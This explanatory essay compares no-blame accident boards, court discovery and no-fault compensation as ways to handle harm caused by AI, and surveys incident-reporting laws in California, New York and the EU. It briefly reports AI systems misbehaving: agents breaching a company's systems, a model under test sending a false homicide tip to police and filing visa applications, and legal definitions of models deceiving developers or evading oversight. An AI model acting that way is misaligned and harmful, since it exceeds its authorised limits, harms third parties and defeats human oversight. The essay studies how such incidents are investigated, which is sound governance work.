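# Investigating AI failures without assigning blame: accident boards, court discovery and no-fault compensation

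## What has to be done after an AI system causes harm

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or breaches the limits its operators set for it. Industrial countries already have institutions that deal with accidents involving other machines. Accident boards for air, rail and marine transport are permanent public bodies, independent of the industry and its regulator, that investigate causes without assigning blame. Courts decide who was at fault and who pays. A few countries also run funds that compensate people for certain injuries regardless of fault. Courts can hear cases about harm caused by AI, but there is no accident board or compensation fund specifically for AI, although an existing board may investigate when the AI is part of a car or an aircraft.

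In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department uses a model to rank arriving patients by urgency, and one night the vendor installs a software update. The next morning a woman comes in with nausea and an aching jaw. The model puts her near the bottom of the queue, though before the update it would have sent her straight to a doctor. She waits four hours with an unrecognised heart attack and survives with a damaged heart.

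Four separate jobs follow. Somebody has to find the cause, which may be the update itself, tests that included too few patients like her, or the hospital's decision to drop a nurse's second look. Somebody has to compensate her, because she has lost income and needs care whatever made the software fail. The software's vendor and its competitors need a reason to test the next update better. Expected penalties or damages can provide one, and their effect on how much care a company takes beforehand is called deterrence. And a person or company with authority over the update or the ward has to answer for what happened.

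A lawsuit attempts all four tasks at once, which makes it attractive but also causes problems. The engineer who knows which test the team skipped is the best source on the cause, but that engineer's testimony could lose the company the case.

### Two meanings of "no-fault"

The term "no-fault" has two meanings in this field. A no-fault investigation does not assign blame. Investigators would ask why the faulty update passed its tests and what would stop the next one, but their report would not say whether the vendor was negligent. The patient would receive no compensation from the investigation, and she could still sue.

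In compensation, "no-fault" means that payment doesn't depend on anyone having been careless. A fund would pay the patient if she showed that her injury came from a covered cause, in this case the delay produced by the model's ranking. Because she could be paid without anyone knowing why the ranking changed, quite possibly nobody would ever find out the reason.

No-blame investigation and no-fault compensation can exist separately. After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates without deciding liability, and the families still sue. A compensation fund could likewise operate without investigators. An argument for one therefore does not necessarily support the other, and proposals for AI need to be sorted by whether they call for investigation, compensation or both before anyone can judge them.

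### What the law can force out, and what it shields

If the patient sues, her lawyers will rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can force the other to hand over documents and data and to answer questions under oath. They could obtain the vendor's test results and its engineers' messages. However, legal privilege lets each side withhold communications with its lawyers and work prepared for a lawsuit. If the vendor's lawyers commission the internal review, the vendor may therefore be able to withhold the review, but not the logs it is based on.

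A protected disclosure is information given to an investigator that the law bars from use against the person or company that gave it. For example, if an engineer admitted that a test was skipped, an injured patient's lawyers could not quote the admission and would have to prove the same fact some other way.

Suppose, finally, that a nurse had noticed the woman's colour and moved her up the queue. The event would then have been a near miss, which could have become an incident but did not. The software would have had the same defect, but without an injury there would have been no claim, and so no court discovery.

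### Who does this work for AI today

Finding the cause falls mostly to the developer. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, describes the investigations of that year's incidents as limited and voluntary. The investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. The public learned of the incidents only because developers, the companies their agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators chose to disclose them.

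Settlements, insurers and courts handle compensation. They also provide deterrence, with some help from statutory fines and bad publicity. Companies answer for harm inconsistently. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. In 2023 its editors began tagging official responses from the companies involved, and only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have one. A response was no more likely when it was known who built and ran the system. The study also found tentative evidence that organisations received fuller responses than individual users did.

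### Duties to report

Governments have so far concentrated on a more modest step, making developers tell the authorities that something has happened. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

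- unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning broadly that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or escape from control;
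- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The threshold is high, and according to GovAI, California officials placed the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents below it. Scott Wiener, the law's author, called that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but by August it was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

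The report can be brief, covering only the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, though officials may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The exemption makes reports confidential, so a journalist cannot obtain one on request, but it falls short of protected disclosure. It does not by itself stop the Attorney General, who enforces the Act through civil penalties, from relying on a report, or a plaintiff from seeking the same facts in discovery. The public will get its first official view from the Office's yearly account to the Legislature of the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first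 due date.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

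The European Union has two sets of reporting rules. Article 73 of its AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report any "serious incident", which includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health, whether the system caused it directly or indirectly. Providers don't have to report near misses under this article. A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, specifies the deadlines for companies that sign it.

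| Rule | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Originally August 2026; EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
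| EU general-purpose AI code | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Underlying duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

The American state laws would almost certainly not cover the triage case, since a hospital ranking tool is seldom a frontier model and a bad ranking is hardly a loss of control. The EU Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses, so the vendor would have to report the case once the delayed rules apply. If the tool also counts as a medical device, the injury would be reported through the EU's older system for such devices. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues more broadly that independent reporting has to cover open models and AI agents as well as the largest developers' systems.

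Deadlines also depend on when someone notices the incident. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that monitors poorly has longer to report an incident after it happens than one that monitors well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

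### The federal process since October 2026

The same batch of Anthropic disclosures prompted a response from the White House. A model under test had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, though the department processed none of them. On 9 October the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI), declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

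The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a reporting system for the laboratories, but the meeting discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

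A day later, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not an outsider is harmed. The agencies also define near misses and ask developers to preserve evidence and notify government. The guidance goes further in substance than the state laws, but it is entirely voluntary.

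Little has become binding since. On 12 November the task force discussed reporting standards for developers, and ways to let operators of critical infrastructure report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but adopted neither, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). An existing federal law protects companies from liability when they share certain cybersecurity information, but it covers only signs of attack and defensive measures, which would not include an engineer's account of a skipped test. It is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. In December six leading companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That pledge is voluntary and has no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

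Proposals in Congress would make incident reporting a legal requirement. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model's attempt to evade oversight or unauthorised access to its weights. The department would have to report the most serious cases to Congress within 48 hours. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) also describes a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes its own reporting requirement.

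### A report is not an investigation

None of these duties requires an independent investigation. California's Office of Emergency Services must "review" the reports that developers send, but reviewing a short plain statement will not establish why a model failed. The EU Act requires providers to investigate their own serious incidents but, as GovAI notes, it does not require an outside investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely across the industry. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, still lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the agency's future tasks.

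Public databases of AI incidents are no substitute for investigations. The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying much safer. But aviation's records are based on specialist investigations, while the AI database relies mainly on press reports, which seldom contain the technical detail a developer would need to avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues cite an exception, a study of the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle, which identified 24 sources of risk. That analysis was possible because the crash was a transport accident and official investigators had published their findings.

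The media also probably report only a small fraction of incidents, according to Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) in *Message Incoming*. Near misses are recorded even less reliably, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. The woman in the triage case might never appear in any database, because she and reporters might never learn that a model had ranked her.

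It is not settled who should investigate the causes of AI failures. Investigators who do not assign blame might learn more than lawyers who can compel evidence. That depends largely on whether engineers speak more freely when nobody can use their words against them or their employer, and on whether a board could get logs and test results that a developer would rather withhold. A no-fault fund could let victims collect money without proving that anyone was careless. The case for a fund depends on whether it would pay more injured people, and sooner, than the courts do, and on whether vendors that no longer fear a verdict would spend less on testing their updates.

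## The case for investigators who do not assign blame

Supporters of accident boards start from the claim that a serious accident in a complex system seldom has only one cause. Suppose the three suspected causes in the triage case, the update, the thin testing and the loss of the nurse's second look, were all real. If any one of them had been different, a doctor would probably have seen the patient in time. The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it, and argued that harm gets through when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people on duty, but others are decisions that designers and managers made months or years earlier, which replacing the people on duty does not fix.

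Supporters of no-blame investigation argue that a search for a culprit tends to end too early. A manager who wants somebody to discipline, or a lawyer who needs one careless defendant with money, can stop at the engineer who skipped a test. The vendor dismisses the engineer, but the hospital carries on without a second check, and a competitor ships a product with the same gap in its test data. The choice of culprit may also be unreliable. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which applies lessons from safety engineering to AI, cites 1984 research showing that the causes people give for an accident can depend on their rank, job satisfaction and involvement in it.

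The other half of the case is that people speak more candidly when they do not fear blame. The same work draws on *Just Culture*, in which the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that people have to feel safe telling what went wrong to those who can fix it. An organisation that fears blame spends money on legal protection that it could otherwise spend on repairs. In the triage case, the engineer may also know why the team skipped a test, such as a deadline, a missing dataset or a manager's assurance that the hospital would check the rankings anyway. An investigator who cannot punish anyone is more likely to hear these reasons, which matter more for preventing the next failure than knowing whom to blame.

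Accident boards are the most visible part of this system, but companies and hospitals also investigate internally. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which proposes similar methods for robots, notes that airlines and hospitals run hundreds or thousands of internal investigations a year, most lasting days or weeks. National boards investigate cases that are too serious, or too awkward for the company, to leave to an internal team.

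### How the NTSB investigates

The US National Transportation Safety Board is the usual model in proposals for AI. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress separated it from the department and told it to evaluate the government agencies responsible for transport safety. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the board handles more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year. It investigates every civil aviation accident but is more selective elsewhere. For example, it investigates freight train accidents only when they cause deaths or significant property damage. It has no power to regulate or to start enforcement action, and under its own rules an investigation has no opposing sides.

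An aviation case begins with the airline's report to the board, over which the airline has little discretion. It must notify the board immediately if, between boarding and disembarking, anyone dies or is seriously injured or the aircraft is substantially damaged. It must also report certain events in which nobody was hurt, such as a flight-control failure or an in-flight fire, so the board learns of some near misses. Until investigators take over, the airline has to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and its own records.

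The board can obtain evidence without voluntary cooperation. Its investigators can enter the site, examine and test the wreckage, and copy company records. The board can also subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Its work takes priority over other federal investigations unless the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, concludes that someone may have caused the crash on purpose, in which case the FBI leads.

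Most of the technical expertise comes from the companies involved. Under the board's party system, the investigator in charge invites organisations whose staff, products or operations played a part in the accident and that can supply qualified specialists. After an airline crash, these would typically be the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, is entitled to take part. The specialists work in groups on subjects such as engines or human performance, each led by a board employee. A party's representative cannot be a lawyer for the company or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. Representatives must also sign a statement that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation. A witness may still bring a lawyer to an interview.

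Each group then writes up its facts, and the board publishes these reports in a public docket, usually with interview records and test data, before it reaches a conclusion. The board may hold a hearing in major cases. The hearing on the January 2025 midair collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people, lasted 33 hours over three days, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

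The companies take no part in the analysis, although they may submit their own proposed findings. Board staff draft the report, and the members debate it in public and vote on the "probable cause". The findings can be severe even though they assign no blame. In the Washington case, the board attributed the collision to the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to keep them apart from airliners, and to its failure to review data and act on earlier recommendations. No-fault investigators say who did what but leave others to decide whether it was negligent.

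Finally, the board issues safety recommendations, 131 of them in 2025, to whoever could prevent a repeat. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each one addressed to the department, but companies have no such duty. The board grades the responses, publishes the grades and keeps pressing recipients to act, sometimes for decades.

### What the evidence rule protects

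Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars any part of a board report on an accident from being admitted or used in a suit for damages arising from the matters the report covers. The board's regulations narrow this bar considerably. Part 835 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines the barred report as the one containing the board's determinations, including probable cause. It treats the investigators' factual reports as separate documents, and the board does not object to their use in litigation. Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation practice, compares the two texts and says the regulation stands despite the statute's unambiguous wording.

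The board's employees may likewise testify about what they observed but may not offer expert opinions, partly to protect the board's impartiality. Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. Litigants cannot use discovery to obtain parts of a transcript that the board has not released, unless a judge reads the transcript privately and decides that the released parts are not enough for a fair trial.

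U.S. law gives only limited protection to safety information that people volunteer. Section 1114 of the U.S. Code requires the board to withhold such information if releasing it would discourage others from coming forward, but only if the information is unrelated to an accident investigation. This protection therefore does not cover what a witness tells the board during an investigation.

The American rule therefore protects the board's conclusions much better than it protects the people who speak to it. If an engineer told the NTSB that the team had skipped a test, the interview could appear in the docket, and an injured person's lawyers could read it and question the engineer under oath about the same facts. The bar on reports stops a jury from simply adopting the board's finding, and it gives companies less reason to fight over each word of a report. But the statute doesn't give witnesses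 legal immunity, so immunity can't explain American aviation's openness.

### Rail, marine and international rules

British law protects witnesses more directly. The UK founded its Marine Accident Investigation Branch in 1989, after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, killing 193 people. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch began work in 2005, after an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train collision of 1999. Rail investigators can require people to answer their questions, and in return neither branch may hand over a witness's statement without a court order. Police and safety regulators must gather their own evidence in separate inquiries.

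National boards are modelled on two international instruments. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), states that the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents. The International Maritime Organization's Casualty Investigation Code has set the same objective for shipping investigations since 2010.

| Regime | What it must investigate | What the law shields | What follows a recommendation |
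|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB (aviation) | Every civil aviation accident | The board's report, in damages suits; unreleased cockpit recordings, unless a judge finds them necessary | Transportation Secretary must answer within 90 days |
| UK rail branch | Collisions and derailments that kill someone, seriously injure five people or cause extensive damage | Witness statements, unless a court orders release | Rail regulator must report back on the action taken |
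| UK marine branch | Most very serious casualties involving UK ships | Witness statements, unless a court orders release; the report, in proceedings about blame | Recipient must say what it will do, or why it will do nothing |
| ICAO Annex 13 | Aircraft accidents, normally by the country where they happen | Recordings and statements, unless an authority decides that the benefit of release outweighs the harm | Receiving state must answer within 90 days |
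| IMO casualty code | Deaths, loss of a ship or severe environmental damage, by the ship's flag state | Records and statements, mostly as recommended practice | State must send its report to the IMO |

All of these protections have exceptions. The EU's 2010 regulation on air accident investigations lets a court or another competent authority release records when the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations, although *Robot Accident Investigation* cites it when describing information from major investigations as usable only for safety. A witness in Europe can therefore expect confidentiality in most cases but cannot rely on it in the worst ones.

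### Boards for digital failures

Computer security researchers have wanted something similar for years. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019) proposed open investigations of IT failures, modeled on those in aviation. It cited the 2017 cyberattack that crippled the shipping company Maersk as a case from which the public could have learned more. Governments already required some reporting of security incidents, but companies had too little incentive to take part, and the schemes usually produced no public record of what had happened or what others should change.

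The United States came closest with the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its members were senior officials and security executives who kept their other jobs. It had no subpoena power and no statute of its own, so companies could choose whether to cooperate. It completed three reviews: of a flaw in the widely used open-source software Log4j, of the hacking group Lapsus$, and of the 2023 theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud.

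The April 2024 Microsoft review is the best evidence that such a board can work without compulsory powers. It traced the theft to a series of avoidable errors and criticised the company's security culture. It also found that Microsoft still didn't know how the attackers had obtained the signing key they used to get in. Microsoft had earlier published a likely explanation, and corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. But Microsoft had large government contracts and was under heavy political pressure to cooperate, and a smaller or less exposed firm could have declined.

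In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had not finished its review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed intrusion into American telephone networks.

The Dutch Safety Board is a statutory body that can investigate in almost any sector. Its investigators can enter premises and require people to hand over information. Dutch law generally bars the use of the board's reports, and of statements made to its investigators, as evidence in court. *Vulnerable through Software* (2021) examined a flaw in remote-access software from the American company Citrix, which attackers exploited around the start of 2020. One of its main findings was that the government's cybersecurity centre had a legal mandate to warn only central government and critical infrastructure, so many other organisations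 with the same flaw received no direct warning. The parties to a damages suit against a single hacked organisation would have had little reason to look for that gap. However, the board's compulsory powers end at the Dutch border, a limit that would matter for any European board investigating an American AI developer.

Finland dealt with its best-known data breach largely through enforcement. An attacker stole the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a chain of psychotherapy clinics, and began demanding ransoms from the patients in October 2020. The data protection authority fined the company, and in 2024 a court sent the attacker to prison. The authority and the court could both compel evidence, but they also had to decide who was at fault. The country's no-fault body, the Safety Investigation Authority, investigated a later breach, the 2024 theft of data from the City of Helsinki's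 education division. The Finnish government can order it to investigate exceptional events outside transport. Its investigators can obtain confidential records but do not address legal responsibility. The Helsinki intruder had used a flaw in a remote-access server for which an update already existed, so it was more useful to find out why nobody had installed the update.

The legal basis of these bodies affects what they can find out and also whether they survive. A departmental memo was enough to end the American board's work, but the Dutch and Finnish parliaments would have to change the law to abolish their boards.

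### Proposals for AI

The EU's AI Act already contains one element of a board system. According to the law firm Freshfields, after a serious incident the provider must tell the authorities before altering the AI system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, much as an airline must leave the wreckage alone. But the provider still investigates itself, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement for providers to report their conclusions. If the system is high-risk, the authority that receives the provider's first notice of the incident also has to decide on measures against the product, such as a market recall.

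According to Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigation authorities, as aviation has done. Ansari adds that aviation keeps airlines, regulators and investigators in separate institutions, and that without this separation operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. Separating reporting from liability could mean several things, however. A rule like the American one would keep an authority's conclusions out of court but leave an engineer's admissions available to plaintiffs. A rule like the Dutch one would protect the admissions too, which would leave plaintiffs with less evidence.

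The most concrete American proposal is smaller. In March 2026 the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, published an investigation framework for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a "sandbox" where companies test AI products under supervision and may be exempt from some rules. Michelle Sipics wrote the framework, modelling it on aviation and health care. State officials, developers and industry experts would investigate an incident together, looking for root causes instead of violations, and companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to publish the findings. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* quotes Sipics saying a national version is "a ways off".

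The Utah design shares the board's purpose but lacks its independence, because the office that would lead the investigation also admits companies to the sandbox and has an interest in the programme's success. The pledge binds only companies that want regulatory relief, so the state has some leverage over them but none over anyone else. The design still has merit as a trial, because it could show at fairly little expense whether developers will explain a failure in detail when the purpose is to learn.

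Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, takes almost the opposite approach. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if the developer had claimed that the model could not help an amateur exploit software flaws, evidence that it had done so would count even if no attack succeeded. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would have access to the model and the relevant documents, would analyse the root causes, and could then require all relevant developers to make changes.

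Ortega's trigger has the advantage of capturing near misses without a predefined list of harms, but it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. The main difference from the NTSB is the power to order changes. In American aviation, the NTSB investigates and the FAA regulates, whereas Ortega's agency would do both. A developer that expects its investigator to impose new obligations has a reason to be guarded, which is the problem that no-fault investigation is supposed to solve.

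Any AI board would also have to decide what counts as one case. An air crash happens at one place and time, whereas a flawed model update can fail in hundreds of hospitals at once. The survey by Sidhu and colleagues lists two unsolved questions: when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. A board could not rely entirely on developers' monitoring to find cases. The survey cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A board would probably need to take reports directly from users and hospitals.

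### A board that can only recommend

Critics of the board model point out that nobody has to follow a board's recommendations. In September 2026, for example, the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations from the Washington collision investigation "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The board uses that label when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or moves too slowly.

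The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said it could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA has not agreed to mandate it. Its head said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The House passed one aviation safety bill by 396 votes to 10. A rival bill, which the Senate had approved unanimously, fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure in the House.

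The NTSB has said in the past that, over the long run, recipients accept about four in five of its recommendations. The poor responses in this case were graded early, and the case was contentious, so they are not a good measure of the board's usual success rate. The same investigation also led to urgent recommendations in March 2025, which the NTSB says the Transportation Secretary acted on immediately. But the FAA had failed to act on earlier warnings about helicopter traffic, and that failure was part of the probable cause.

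Defenders reply that the lack of power is deliberate, because a board that could order changes would end up investigating the results of its own orders, and companies would treat its staff as regulators. But the arrangement requires a regulator that can turn good advice into rules, as the FAA can, however slowly, for aviation. Frontier AI in the United States has no such regulator, so an AI board's recommendations would go mainly to companies that were free to ignore them.

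### Unpublished reports, short staff and interested experts

The rest of the industry can learn from a board's investigation only if the board publishes its findings. Mark Searle, director of safety at the airline association IATA, said in November 2026 that countries publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate under international rules, and that the figure was not improving. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) gives two common explanations: investigating bodies have too few qualified staff, and some cases are politically sensitive because investigators suspect that someone crashed the aircraft on purpose. China has yet to publish its final report on a 2022 China Eastern crash. If states withhold crash reports despite a treaty system that expects them within a year, they may be at least as reluctant to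 publish reports about an AI model that they regard as a strategic asset.

Staff shortages affect rich countries as well. The NTSB's workforce fell from 445 in the 2024 financial year to 416 in September 2025, after retirements and a federal hiring freeze, and the board expected more departures. It still adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, 18% more than the year before. About twenty pages of its annual report list accident investigations that it did not complete, most of them on the railways. The board names AI among the technologies making its investigations harder. A new AI board would have to recruit at government salaries from the small group of specialists that AI developers employ.

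Thin staffing makes a board dependent on the companies it investigates. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND study commissioned by the NTSB, found that the party system, in which manufacturers supply specialists to an investigation, created potential conflicts of interest. It urged the board to draw more on independent experts. The manufacturers' specialists know the product best, but they work for a company that may later be sued. They also see the evidence early, while the families of the dead cannot take part and rely on briefings. The board can discipline a party that abuses its position. It removed Tesla from one crash investigation in 2018 for releasing information, and in 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative material after the company discussed a case with reporters. But these sanctions punish leaks and would do little about a company specialist who quietly steers a working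 group away from an awkward test.

AI would probably make this dependence worse. Airlines, regulators and rival manufacturers all employ people who understand jet engines, and investigators can examine the wreckage themselves. With a proprietary model, the developer may hold both the evidence and most of the knowledge needed to interpret it. A board could reduce the risk by inviting experts from competitors or universities, though competitors have their own interests.

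### Evidence that boards reduce accidents

Commercial flying has become far safer during the decades in which accident boards have operated, but that trend alone does not show that the boards made it safer. The same period brought more reliable engines, better simulators, collision-warning systems and tighter regulation. Boards recommended some of these improvements, but others would have come anyway, and nobody appears to have separated the two by convincingly comparing similar industries with and without a board. Homendy concedes that the NTSB's full effect is hard to quantify because its successes are accidents that do not happen. Even in an industry with a reputation for learning, not every company behaved honestly. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* describes Boeing's internal culture as a breeding ground for irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs.

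The claim about multiple causes has come closest to being tested. In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan studied the accident and incident records of US airlines. Airlines whose earlier mishaps had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. The researchers suggested that varied causes lead an airline to search more broadly instead of simply blaming the pilot. The benefit appeared mainly among specialist airlines, while generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from improvements in technology. The study supports the idea that a wider search for causes can prevent accidents, but it cannot show what an accident board contributes, because every airline in it operated under the same board.

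## The case for lawsuits and compelled disclosure

Accident boards rely on the companies they investigate for much of their expertise and some of their evidence, which supporters of lawsuits see as a serious weakness. A company that has found something damaging has a reason to hide it from investigators as well as customers. Public agencies are also often short of staff. They may be subject to what political scientists call regulatory capture, in which officials come to share the industry's view of its problems or hope to work in the industry later.

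American injury lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, often about a third of what the client recovers, and pay the costs of the case until it ends. A memo proving that the company knew of the danger can multiply the award, so the lawyer has a reason to keep investigating after an overworked inspector would have closed the file. The lawyer can also ask a judge to order the company to answer questions, which journalists and academics cannot do.

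Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *When All Else Fails* (2006) that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to encourage product safety, at least where manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge it. Most legal scholars at the time thought regulators were better than courts at keeping dangerous products off the market. But a regulator often has to decide what to demand before it knows what information exists, whereas a plaintiff's lawyer can start from one injury and trace an email to the test it mentions, then the test to the engineer who ran it.

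Courts have no such advantage where the facts are already public or the main task is to weigh a large body of science. But AI developers hold most of the test results, logs and internal messages that would explain a failure, so Wagner's argument will often apply to AI failures.

Lawsuits can also prompt regulation. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Omniscient Agency Myth* gives the example of the Dalkon Shield, a faulty contraceptive device that American women used in the early 1970s. Litigation over it helped persuade Congress to pass a law on medical devices. The Center, which campaigns for stronger regulation, also cites a medical journal article reporting that official changes to drug labels often come several years after the evidence for them.

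### Discovery in an AI case

If the triage patient sues the software vendor in an American court, her complaint becomes public when she files it, but it can contain only what she already knows or suspects.

The vendor's obligations may begin earlier, because it has to stop deleting anything relevant once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Here that means the logs from that night, the engineers' messages and working copies of the model from before and after the update. AI companies routinely delete logs and retire old models, so a vendor that acts late could lose the best evidence. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright suit brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. The public seldom hears about preservation unless the two sides argue about it in court, as they did in that case.

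The patient could then send written requests for test results, records of the training data, logs for similar patients and messages about the release date. In federal court, the vendor normally has 30 days to answer. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs suing over ChatGPT will ask for safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The vendor can object that a request is irrelevant, seeks privileged material or is out of proportion to the case.

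The copyright litigation is the best guide to how much disclosure a judge will order. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI (2025) objected that this would be among the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered by a US district court. The logs excluded deleted chats, temporary chats and enterprise customers' chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. In January 2026 a magistrate judge rejected most of the plaintiffs' requests to widen discovery, but in March OpenAI had to produce tens of millions of logs and an executive's personal journal, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*.

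The two sides also argue about how far back discovery should go. In litigation over claims that Meta's platforms addict children, the court set a different start date for each feature, the earliest being January 2006 for Facebook's news feed (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025). With an early start date for an AI model, discovery might cover decisions about training data that the developer made years before the product went on sale.

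This material does not enter the public court file just because one side gives it to the other. Reporters may learn from a ruling that a journal exists but not what it contains.

Lawyers can question witnesses under oath in depositions, including people outside the defendant company, usually for up to seven hours each in federal cases. In March 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the chief executive of Anthropic to testify in a suit by authors against OpenAI (the ruling is listed in Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*). A deposition transcript normally stays private until one side files it with the court or uses it at trial.

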